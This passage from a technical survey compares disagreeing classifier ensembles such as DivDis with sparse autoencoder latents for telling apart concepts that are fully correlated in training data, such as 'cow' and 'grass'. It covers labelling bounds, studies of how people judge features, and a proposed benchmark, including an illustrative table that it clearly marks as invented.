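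The ranking can still select redundant examples, since it picks them all at once. Suppose there are four heads, for "cow", "grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass". A cow on sand and a camel on grass each split the heads two against two, so both kinds of photograph get the same score. If the top two photographs both show cows on sand, labelling them leaves two heads that fit equally well. A user can avoid this by ranking the examples again after each label, using only the heads that have been right so far. If the cow on sand has label 1, the remaining heads are "cow" and "cow or grass", and they disagree only on camels on grass.

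The alternative is to label randomly chosen target examples. A person can label them before the heads are trained, because the choice of examples doesn't depend on the heads. But many of the labeled examples will be cows on grass and camels on sand, which can't help choose a head.

### How many labels are needed

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two methods that train on labelled target examples. One trained an ordinary classifier on the source data plus the labelled examples, which all had unusual combinations such as waterbirds on land. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained on the source data and then retrained only the last layer on labelled examples balanced across the groups. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation, DivDis did better with four labels than either method with 128. On the images that join a digit to a car or truck, one label was enough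 to pick the better head, compared with about 32 when the images to label were chosen at random.

DivDis needs so few labels because it uses them only to select one of two finished classifiers, while the other two methods use them to adjust a network's weights. DivDis also trains on unlabelled target data, which the other two don't use, so the methods differ in more than how they use labels. The labels came from the datasets, so the experiments don't show how often a person would label these examples correctly.

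An appendix to the DivDis paper gives a bound on the number of labels. Suppose there are N heads, and the best head's error rate on the target data is lower than the second best's by Δ. Then

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to select the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to be from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error.

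The next table shows the bound for the photographs when one head follows "cow" perfectly, the other follows "grass" perfectly, and δ = 0.05. If "cow" is correct, the grass head is wrong on every example where the two heads disagree, so Δ equals the mix rate.

| Mix rate | Random labels, according to the bound | Random labels for a 95% chance of including a disagreement example | Labels if the person sees only disagreement examples |
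|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 29 | 1 |

The bound is much higher than the actual requirement here because it also covers heads that make mistakes. The number of heads has little effect on it. At Δ = 0.5, going from two heads to 64 raises the bound from 36 labels to 63. The gap between the best two heads has more effect, and that gap tends to shrink as an ensemble grows. If two heads are almost identical, the bound becomes very large, but then it hardly matters which one the person chooses.

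The bound assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to DivDis's usual ranking. The examples with the most extreme disagreement may be unusual in other ways, and the worse head could be right on them. A compromise is to draw at random from all the examples on which the heads give different labels. The heads are equally accurate on the rest, so whichever is more accurate on these examples is also more accurate overall. For the perfect cow and grass heads, Δ is 1 in this sample, and the bound falls to nine labels at either mix rate.

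Real heads make mistakes, so relying on one label is risky. Suppose a bird head is right on 82% of the disagreement examples, about the worst-group accuracy that DivDis reached on Waterbirds. A person who labels one of these examples at random would choose the wrong head 18% of the time, but labeling five would reduce that to about 4%.

### When no candidate on the list is correct

Two photographs, one of a cow on sand and one of a camel on grass, are enough to tell apart all four functions of "cow" and "grass". The table also shows how heads for "cow" and "grass" would do on both photographs.

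| Label of the cow on sand | Label of the camel on grass | Function that fits | "Cow" head | "Grass" head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cow | 2 right | 0 right |
| 0 | 1 | Grass | 0 right | 2 right |
| 0 | 0 | Cow and grass | 1 right | 1 right |
| 1 | 1 | Cow or grass | 1 right | 1 right |

If the list contains only "cow" and "grass" but the person meant "cow and grass", each head gets one of the two photographs right. This tie is a sign that neither candidate fits, but DivDis's selection rule still returns the head with the highest accuracy, however low that is. A user should therefore check the winning head's accuracy.

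Labelling more photographs of both kinds shows what has gone wrong. Suppose the person labels eight cows on sand and eight camels on grass. If the intended concept is "cow and grass", the cow head is right on all eight camels and wrong on all eight cows. The user can build the missing candidate by answering 1 only when both heads do. A cow head that was merely inaccurate would probably make some mistakes on both kinds. If the intended concept is unrelated to either head, such as the direction the animal faces, both heads will be right about half the time on each kind.

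This check fails if all the labelled photographs show the same kind of disagreement. If all sixteen show cows on sand, a user who wants "cow and grass" would label every one negative. The grass head would do the same, so the user would have no reason to doubt it. The risk is greater in unbalanced data such as Waterbirds, where a ranking by disagreement may return mostly landbirds on water. Taking half of the examples from each direction of disagreement avoids this.

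### Naming a latent and scoring the name

A language model usually writes a latent's description, which is then tested on new examples. In HypotheSAEs, the model only marks whether each text fits the description. In other versions of the test, it predicts how strongly the latent activates, and the description scores high if the predictions are accurate.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the procedure to images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model received the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a latent, and inferred the concept. It then predicted the latent's activation on each patch of ten other images, five that strongly activated the latent and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual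 activations.

This test covered 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect prediction. A control with shuffled captions scored about zero, so the captions carried information. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a latent is hard to understand, since the caption may have left out what the latent detects.

A latent can also score high when its description fits it badly. Suppose a latent described as "cow" fires on every breed except Holsteins, which make up 40% of cows. The strongly activating images in the test will all show cows of other breeds. If cows appear in 1% of the image collection, a random image has a 0.4% chance of showing a Holstein, and five random images have about a 2% chance of including one. The problem will therefore almost never show up in the test.

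### Latents that miss examples of their own concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for this kind of mismatch in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short passages that activate it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They then estimated sensitivity as the share of new passages on which the latent fired.

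They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they tested, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use their descriptions to predict when they fire. Even so, 82 of these fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable passages. To check this, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, didn't know which passages were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the activating ones, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the latent. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The latents had therefore missed texts that people considered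 typical of the concept.

About 6% of the readable latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Such low sensitivity could be more common among the latents that Tian and colleagues excluded because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These made up about 79% of the latents sampled from this SAE. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A user who chooses a larger dictionary to cover more concepts may therefore get latents that represent each concept less completely.

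Suppose the latent described as "cow" is tested on 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, and it fires on 60 of the cows and none of the camels. Measured against this description, its precision is 100%, because every photograph it fires on shows a cow. Its recall is 60%, because it misses 40 cows, all of them Holsteins. A person who approves the word "cow" expects a classifier that finds every cow, but a classifier that used this latent would mislabel the Holsteins and have an accuracy of 80%.

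The approved description and the latent are in effect two different classifiers. A user who wants the concept in the description can have a language model label each photograph by whether it shows a cow, or train a new classifier on examples of cows. A user who wants to use the latent should measure precision and recall on examples that fit the description, including ones that don't activate the latent.

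### Making heads readable

There are ways to show a person what an unnamed head responds to. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed to a classifier's answer. It weights each of the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the answer depends on it, then adds them up. DivDis heads share everything except the last layer, so their heat maps combine the same feature maps with different weights.

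In the test with digits and vehicles, both heads gave the same label to a source image, but one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. A person who knows that the label refers to the vehicle can choose the right head from this one image, without labelling any target examples. Six more images gave equally clear results. If someone has outlined the relevant objects, a program can compare the heat maps with the outlines.

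This is an easy case for heat maps because the digit and vehicle occupy separate halves of the image. One of the CelebA tasks used to test DivDis pairs a slightly open mouth with lipstick. Heat maps for both concepts would highlight the mouth, so a person couldn't tell the two heads apart by location. Brightness is also hard for heat maps because it can affect every part of an image.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an apocryphal story about a military system that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect the weather. Their training images showed tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days, which made brightness a misleading cue. A classifier separated these images perfectly, but it mistook many forests for tanks on new images in which brightness and tanks varied more independently.

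Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the original labels. To show how the two differed, the researchers picked two unlabelled images. One was the image that the original classifier most clearly labelled "tank" but the new one labelled "forest", and the other was the reverse. They thought this pair was enough for a person to see that the second classifier was correct.

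The pair lets the person choose a classifier by labelling two images, and it also suggests what the original classifier had been detecting. The choice is more reliable than the interpretation, because two images can differ in many ways besides brightness. Showing several pairs would help the person see which difference recurs. The researchers illustrated the result with thirty images and didn't publish the algorithm or an accuracy figure, so the example shows a way to present candidates more than it measures how well the method works.

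These pairs have to exist in the target data unless a program creates them. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that changes the classifier's answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that generates such images and uses a teacher's feedback to correct the classifier. It did better than alternative methods on five datasets without being given the misleading cue in advance. For the photographs, the program might replace the grass behind a cow with sand, so that the classifier no longer labels the image "cow". The person could then say that the animal is still a cow. This could supply a disagreement example even when the mix rate is zero, if the program can make a convincing picture of a combination that it may never have been trained on.

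### How well people judge features

The researchers who rated hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, or chose latents to remove with SHIFT, were used to such material. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested untrained people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The features were a network's own units, not SAE latents, but the participants' task was similar to judging a list of latents.

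The researchers started with an image classifier whose last layer combines 2,048 features. They retrained that layer with a penalty that removes most connections, so each ImageNet class used only about 20 to 30 features. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Participants saw pictures representing five of the features that the classifier used for one class, along with each feature's weight, and picked which of three photographs best matched the class. They didn't know the name of the class, so they had to rely on the features. In 63.0% of 1,000 tasks with the sparse layer, they chose the photograph that the classifier rated highest. With the original layer, they did so in 35.6%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

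The difference supports giving people short lists. People can learn a good deal about a classifier's decision from five features out of 20 or 30, but very little from five out of a much larger number. Even with the short list, people were wrong in more than a third of the tasks, so they would probably need to see more examples before choosing a classifier for an important purpose.

Wong and colleagues also asked participants to describe what activates a feature and to say whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Images from a single class might share several patterns, leaving participants unsure which one mattered, so the researchers showed strongly activating images from two different classes. This also helps with completely correlated concepts. For example, if a latent that fires on cows on grass also fires on football pitches, it probably detects grass.

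Participants found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original one. One pattern was a chain-link fence, which the classifier associated with baseball players. The researchers confirmed this by adding a fence to photographs from other classes, which changed the classifier's prediction to "ballplayer". People may therefore be able to identify a misleading cue that nobody had labelled, but this part of the study didn't test whether they could find every cue that fits the labels.

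In a more recent study, Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 participants describe two SAE latents from images that activated them, then predict how strongly each latent would respond to other images. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations, with the variation between participants.

| Latent | Participants | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.66 |
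| Water | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.88 |

Most participants identified "branches" and "water" correctly, but they had more trouble predicting where the latent would fire. Their results varied widely, especially for water. Seven of the 16 recognised all or almost all of the images that didn't activate the latent at all, and these participants had written more detailed descriptions. A detailed description may therefore help a person reject a latent that doesn't quite match the intended concept. The study used only two latents, though, so it can't show how well people would do on a typical dictionary.

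Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of a latent, as images or text, and predicts which of two photographs activates it more strongly. The test covers 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and image model, far more than most studies with people could manage. But a language model's success doesn't show that a person would understand the same explanation. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, the language model outperformed the average participant on both latents, even though it read captions while the participants looked at the images.

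### Examples that a person cannot label

Labels identify the intended concept only if the person labels the disagreement examples correctly. If an engineer can't see the bugs on which two heads disagree, more labels from that engineer only make the wrong choice look more certain. The DivDis bound doesn't help, because it measures errors against the labels the user supplies.

Running the code on many inputs might reveal the bugs and give better labels. If no better source of labels exists, the engineer has to judge descriptions of the candidates instead.

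Some examples have no clear label. A ranking by disagreement may place photographs that are blurred or cropped, or that contain both a cow and a camel, near the top because the heads classify them differently. If the person has to answer 1 or 0, these labels will be close to guesses. The program should let the person skip an example, and the user should check whether the skipped ones have something in common. They may be a kind of example for which the person hasn't yet decided what the label should mean.

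In medicine, even a clear example can be expensive to label. Only a trained reader can tell whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and some cases need another test. But anyone who knows that a chest drain is a treatment can reject "chest drain" as the meaning of the label.

### Descriptions that are too vague or too numerous

A person can't use a description to choose among candidates if it fits several of them. If a language model describes both a grass latent and a sand latent as "outdoor scene", the person has no reason to treat them differently. Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the common words in their generated explanations were generic. Tian and colleagues saw a similar problem with text. When they added automatic descriptions to the passages they gave the language model, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too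 general.

Showing the person examples alongside the description can help. Examples near the boundary of the concept are often the most informative, such as a meadow with a cow, a meadow without one, and a cow in a barn. If the latent fires on both meadows but not on the cow in the barn, the person can correct "cow" to "grass" before deciding whether to accept it.

The number of candidates is also a problem. In *BlueGlass* (2025), a person interprets each latent of an object detector by looking at the 64 detections that activate it most. This revealed a latent for hands, which influenced the detector's predictions of knives and mobile phones even when no such object was visible. The procedure works well for one latent, but 10,000 latents would require looking at 640,000 detections. People therefore need a shorter list, ranked by how well the latents fit the labels or how much they influence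 the classifier.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that human inspection doesn't scale and proposes an automatic test. It flags a concept as spurious if the classifier relies on it but the concept rarely occurs with the target class in an unbiased environment. The test would flag grass, for example, if a classifier relied on it to recognize cows but cows in the unbiased data usually stood on something else. Grass might accompany most cows even in a representative collection, so choosing the unbiased data partly determines which concepts count as spurious, a decision the person would otherwise make.

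Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had AI agents judge the latents instead. They used chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain. One agent looked for latents that represented tubes, and another for misleading cues in general. The researchers then trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the latents the agents had selected. In several versions of the experiment, this classifier matched or outperformed one trained on balanced data, although nobody had labelled the drains for the agents.

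Both agents selected latents for tubes in various positions. The general agent also selected latents for electrocardiogram leads, text markers and the edges of the image, any of which could have helped a classifier predict the label without using evidence from the lung. An agent could mistakenly reject a latent for a real sign of disease, and the penalty would then reduce the classifier's use of it. A radiologist could check for this by reading the descriptions of the rejected latents and looking at a few X-rays that activate each one, which would take much less time than reviewing the whole dictionary.

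## Comparing and combining the two lists on one dataset

No published study appears to run a sparse autoencoder and an ensemble such as DivDis on the same ambiguous data and compare the resulting lists. Daniels and colleagues call early interpretability results, including SHIFT, promising, but consider such methods far from reliable at characterising how a network will behave on new kinds of input. Their experiments didn't include a dictionary.

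### Why the published numbers can't be compared

The Waterbirds results come closest to a comparison because researchers have tried both approaches on that dataset, though the two experiments had little in common besides the images. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 24.6% after background latents were ablated, while ACE's was 70.9%.

| | Joseph and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
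| Model | CLIP, not trained on the bird labels | A network trained on the bird labels |
| Worst-group accuracy before the method | 22.4% | 51.1% |
| Use of background labels | To select the latents | To match heads to concepts when scoring them |
| What the method did | Removed a known cue | Trained two heads to disagree |

Neither accuracy figure measures how many concepts a method can list.

The CelebA results are even less comparable, because Joseph and colleagues treated gender as the intended concept, while in the ensemble experiments on hair colour it was the misleading cue. For text, Marks and colleagues used biographies, while Daniels and colleagues used Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

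Even the same method can produce very different results on the same dataset. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary training on Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50 network reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.4% in their own implementation, while an earlier paper had reported 7.9%. This gap is larger than most improvements that researchers attribute to new methods.

### A fair test

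A fair test needs a dataset whose alternative concepts the experimenters already know. Suppose every cow in the source data stands on grass, under a blue sky, beside a fence, and every camel stands on sand, under a grey sky, with no fence. "Cow", "grass", "blue sky" and "fence" all fit the labels perfectly. The target data contain all 16 combinations of animal, ground, sky and fence in equal numbers, so any two of these concepts disagree on half of the photographs. Some cow photographs and some camel photographs also include a person, so "person" doesn't fit the labels and a method that lists it has made an obvious mistake.

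Both methods use the same layer of the same pretrained network. The experimenters train the SAE on a broad image collection and the ensemble's heads on the source labels. Both methods can also use the unlabelled target data. Keeping the network fixed might disadvantage DivDis, which can normally adjust the whole network, so a second version of the test should let it do so.

Each method's list must also contain the same number of candidates, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) found this problem in a benchmark for systems that generate hypotheses. A language model recovered 40% of the correct hypotheses when given a ranking of the most important variables, and 33% without one. When all systems were limited to the same number of proposals, the model performed similarly with and without the ranking.

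The experimenters then measure three things:

- **Coverage** is the share of the four known concepts that the method finds. A candidate counts as finding a concept if it gives the same answer on at least 90% of the target photographs. "Cow and grass" matches "cow" on only 75%, so it doesn't count.
- **Precision** is the share of candidates that are real, after merging duplicates. An unplanned concept also counts if people recognise it and it fits the source labels.
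- **Answers needed** is how many answers a person must give to reach the intended concept. Each known concept takes a turn as the intended one, and the person can give at most 20 answers.

The experimenters should measure coverage twice for each latent, once using the photographs on which it fires and once using those that fit its description, because these two sets can differ.

The people who answer must not know how the dataset was built. They can label photographs or judge descriptions, and the experimenters should record how long they take as well as how many answers they give. In the *Clarify* study, people took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset to describe what a classifier was getting wrong. The paper cites an earlier finding that people need 4.4 to 10.2 minutes to label 100 simple images of handwritten characters. At that rate, they could label about 26 to 61 images in 2.7 minutes.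 Accepting or rejecting a description is probably faster than writing one.

The experimenters should repeat the test with different random seeds and mix rates, including a mix rate of zero. They should also test a plain ensemble, to show how much of the disagreeing ensemble's score comes from the disagreement loss, and a random dictionary, to show how much of the sparse autoencoder's score comes from its trained latents.

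### An example with invented numbers

All the results in this table are invented. They show how the measures work and don't predict which method would win.

| | Dictionary | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates submitted | 8 | 8 |
| Duplicates | 3 | 1 |
| Known concepts found | Cow, grass, blue sky | Cow, grass, fence |
| Other candidates | One combination, one chance match | One combination, three arbitrary patterns |
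| Coverage | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Precision | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The two lists have the same coverage but omit different concepts. Together they contain all four, along with six other candidates, so the precision of the combined list is only 40%.

Suppose the dictionary's list begins with "grass", "blue sky" and "cow", and the intended concept is one of these. A person who reads the descriptions in order needs one to three answers to reach it, or two on average. With the ensemble, a well-chosen photograph can rule out about half of the remaining heads, so three correct labels can be enough to choose among seven.

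The methods differ more when the intended concept is missing from the list. If the person meant "fence", they reject all five descriptions from the dictionary and know the list is incomplete. If they meant "blue sky", one of the ensemble's heads may fit the first three labels by luck. Each further label on a random target photograph has about a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, so three more labels would expose it about 88% of the time.

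At a mix rate of zero, the ensemble's coverage might fall to one concept in four. The dictionary's list would not change if the user selected latents using only the source labels.

### Using latents to choose which examples to label

The two methods can also be combined in at least three ways, although none appears to have been tested in a published experiment.

The simplest combination uses latents in place of heads. The user scores each latent against the source labels and keeps those that match nearly all of them. The user then runs the target photographs through the SAE and merges latents that fire on the same photographs. Each remaining latent acts as a classifier that outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. The user finds the photograph that divides these classifiers most evenly, asks a person to label it, and repeats the process.

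For example, a photograph of a cow on grass under a grey sky, with no fence, divides the four known concepts evenly. If the person labels it 1, "cow" and "grass" remain, and a photograph of a cow on sand separates them. Two labels are therefore enough if the latents are perfect, and nobody has to trust any descriptions or train an ensemble.

Real latents make mistakes. If the cow latent misses Holsteins, a photograph of a Holstein on sand would remove it from the list, so it is safer to reduce its weight gradually. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, do this for the heads of an ensemble. Their method, HyRe, gives candidate k the weight

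w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of labelled examples that the candidate got wrong. If the cow latent is wrong on one of five photographs and the grass latent on four, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The cow latent wins despite its mistake.

HyRe was designed for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The researchers attached 100 heads to an existing reward model, trained them on general preference data, and then weighted them using a few labelled examples from each new dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark for models with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

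| | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| All heads weighted equally | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, one label per dataset | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, five labels | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, ten labels | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best weights, chosen with test data | 93.1 | 97.2 |

A few labels helped, but the smaller model needed five just to match the original. The last row shows that some combinations of heads were better than those found with ten labels.

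These results don't show that the heads represented different human concepts. HyRe has no disagreement loss. It adds the output of a fixed random network to each head to make the heads differ, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee diversity. HyRe also did no better than weighting the heads equally on four datasets where the inputs had changed in other ways, such as photographs from new locations. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned what those datasets required.

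### Training disagreeing heads on latents

Another combination makes an ensemble readable by using latents as its inputs. The user runs the source and target photographs through the SAE and trains several linear heads on the latents' activations. Head i computes

score_i = b_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j,

where z_j is the activation of latent j, w_ij is its weight and b_i is a constant. The user trains the heads with the usual source loss and the disagreement loss from DivDis or ACE. A lasso penalty makes most of the weights zero.

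After training, one head might give weights of 2.0 to "cow" and 0.8 to "horns", while another gives 1.9 to "grass" and 0.6 to "meadow". A person could read these heads almost like a list of latents. Each latent's contribution to a score is exactly w_ij z_j, so computing it doesn't require the approximations that Marks and colleagues used for deep networks. A head that spreads small weights over hundreds of unrelated latents is probably following an arbitrary pattern.

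Training the heads to disagree also reduces duplicates. "Grass" and "meadow" latents fire on almost the same target photographs, so two heads can't disagree much if one relies on "grass" and the other on "meadow". A linear head can also combine latents to represent "cow and grass" or to reassemble a concept that the dictionary has split by breed.

But if the dictionary has no information about fences, no head can learn "fence". The user could train an additional head on the SAE's reconstruction error, which contains what the dictionary left out. That head's weights wouldn't be readable, but the examples where it disagreed with the other heads might reveal the missing concept.

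*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests a related idea without a dictionary or unlabelled target data. The method finds the direction in a pretrained network's activations that best predicts the source labels, then the most predictive direction perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has d directions. It then trains a linear classifier on these directions using a small number of target labels.

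With between 2 and 128 target labels per class, this method generally matched or beat ordinary linear probing, with reported gains of 5–15% when labels were scarce. On Living17, a set of animal photographs, it reached 91.2% accuracy with one label per class, compared with 87.1% for linear probing. The researchers also used a target validation set to choose the number of directions and other settings, so these label counts understate how many labels a user would need.

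They prove a bound that describes a trade-off between coverage and labelling. If w* is the best linear classifier for the target data and M is the number of target labels, the excess error is at most on the order of

‖(I − Π_d) w*‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M,

where Π_d projects onto the d directions, B bounds the loss, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term measures how much of the best classifier lies outside the chosen directions, and it shrinks as d grows. The second term grows with d. Using four times as many directions requires about four times as many labels to keep √d / √M constant.

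The directions that Project and Probe finds needn't be concepts. Suppose the network represents a cow on grass as (1, 1) and a camel on sand as (−1, −1), with the first coordinate for the animal and the second for the ground. The most predictive direction weights both coordinates equally. The perpendicular direction measures the difference between them, which is zero for every source photograph. Neither direction represents "cow", but their sum depends only on the animal, so a few target labels can produce a good cow classifier. Project and Probe can therefore cover the intended concept without providing a list that a person can read.

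Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, work with classifiers that are readable by design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as wing pattern and beak shape, and then uses only those predictions to identify a bird. The researchers train M such models together. They minimise the largest label loss and the largest concept loss of any model, and reward the models for having different concept predictions. The reward is based on

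1 − average cosine similarity between the models' concept vectors.

The concepts come from human annotations or automatic naming methods, not from an SAE. The researchers report more diversity than their baselines, with much less memory. This supports the idea that accurate models can differ in ways people can understand.

However, their reward might not separate "cow" from "grass". Two models that predict all the named concepts perfectly have identical concept vectors, even if one classifies by the animal and the other by the ground. Heads trained on latents avoid this problem because the loss compares their final predictions on target photographs.

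### Naming what the heads disagree about

A user who has already trained an ensemble can use a dictionary to interpret it, even if the heads and the dictionary come from different networks. The user divides the target photographs into those where head 1 outputs 1 and head 2 outputs 0, those where the outputs are reversed, and those where both heads give the same output. The user then makes two comparisons for each latent.

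The direction score is the share of first-group photographs on which the latent fires minus the share of second-group photographs on which it fires. The disagreement score is the share of all disagreement examples on which it fires minus the same share for the other photographs. Two pairs of heads illustrate why both scores are needed. In the first pair, one head follows "cow" and the other follows "grass". In the second pair, both heads follow "cow", but the second head reverses its answers for photographs from a second camera. As in the earlier camera example, the four kinds of photograph are equally common, and the second camera took half of each.

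| Latent | Direction, "cow" and "grass" | Disagreement, "cow" and "grass" | Direction, camera pair | Disagreement, camera pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Grass | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

For the cow and grass heads, only the direction score is informative. "Cow" fires on half of the disagreement examples and half of the other examples, so its disagreement score is zero. For the camera pair, the disagreement score shows that the heads differ only on photographs from the second camera.

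The user should check the highest-scoring latents on target photographs that weren't used to select them, to rule out chance matches. The scores are also only correlations, so they can't establish that a head responds to grass. To test that, the user can replace the grass in a few photographs and see whether the head's answers change.

People can name the concepts themselves. In Clarify, they see images from one class, split into those a classifier labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly. They describe what the misclassified images have in common, for example "forest". Clarify then uses CLIP to estimate how well each training image fits the description, and divides the images into two groups based on these estimates. It retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise the average loss on whichever group has the higher loss, so that the classifier does well on both.

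In a test of Clarify with 26 non-experts, average worst-group accuracy was 69.8% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.4% and 65.8% for the best baseline that used only class labels. The Clarify averages use each person's best description, chosen by worst-group accuracy, which a real user couldn't calculate without group labels. Still, many participants described the forest or water backgrounds, and some noticed that the CelebA classifier had trouble with dark or bleached blond hair, a problem the researchers hadn't known about.

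In a separate test, the researchers used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and described 31 groups of images that a classifier often got wrong. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%. An automated alternative often proposed words closely related to the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with its suggestions didn't help on the classes they compared.

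Clarify needs examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the source photographs may contain none when the correlation is complete. An ensemble could solve this by replacing the correct and incorrect groups with two groups of photographs on which the heads disagree, one for each direction of disagreement. A person could then describe how the groups differ before anyone has labelled the target photographs. The highest-scoring latents could serve as suggestions, and Lee and colleagues also recommend prompting people with automatically generated keywords. This procedure would test whether people can recognise what separates two heads, which the original study didn't measure.

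### Agents that search for several hypotheses

A language-model agent can also look for several explanations of the same outcome. *Searching for What Matters* introduces HypAgent, which searches large tables of data. The agent proposes variables that might affect the outcome, tests them on a sample, and investigates the best one using the full table. Once it accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts the part of the outcome that the hypothesis predicts and looks for variables that explain the rest.

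The benchmark has 15 artificial datasets based on real tables, with 351 planted hypotheses in total. HypAgent had a precision of 0.47 and found 51% of the planted hypotheses. Claude Code, the best of the other systems on a combined measure of precision and recall, had a precision of 0.31 and found 39%. Removing the subtraction step increased duplicates by 69% and lowered HypAgent's recall by 12 percentage points.

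But subtraction would hide a completely correlated alternative, as lasso can, because once the agent has accepted "grass", nothing remains for "cow" to explain. A user looking for alternatives should therefore have the agent test every candidate against the original labels.

The results also suggest that an agent would need help with a large dictionary. HypAgent's combined score on the benchmark fell from 0.61 with 50 variables to 0.45 with 100. For 119 of the 172 hypotheses it missed, the agent had found a relevant variable but described it incorrectly, for example by getting the form or size of its effect wrong. In the photographs, the agent might similarly find the cow latent but not recognise that the labels could mean "cow or grass".

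### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the target data contain disagreement examples, whether a good dictionary is available, and what the person can judge. A good dictionary has separate latents for concepts that always occur together in the source data. The user can test this on concepts that already have labels. In a test called Targeted Probe Perturbation, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each concept, ablate the latents most relevant to one concept, and check whether only that concept's probe gets worse.

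| Disagreement examples in the target data | Good dictionary | The person can | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Label examples | Use latents to choose the examples |
| Yes | Yes | Judge descriptions | Train disagreeing heads on latents |
| Yes | No | Label examples | Train ACE or DivDis, then label disagreement examples |
| Yes | No | Judge descriptions | Train an ensemble and have people describe how the two groups of disagreement examples differ |
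| No | Yes | Judge descriptions | List the latents that predict the source labels |
| No | Yes | Label examples | Use latents to suggest missing combinations, then collect or create examples |
| No | No | Either | Collect more varied data first |

A user often won't know whether the target data contain disagreement examples. If several latents match the source labels but fire on different target photographs, that is one sign that the data do. Without a dictionary, the user can train an ensemble and inspect a few of its disagreements, but the heads may disagree even if the concepts agree on every target photograph.

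A person who can both label examples and judge descriptions can use each to check the other. The person might reject "grass" and "blue sky" by name, then label a few cows on sand and camels on grass to test whether the remaining candidate, "cow", behaves as described. If it misclassifies several of them, the person should look for the concept it actually follows before adding more labels.
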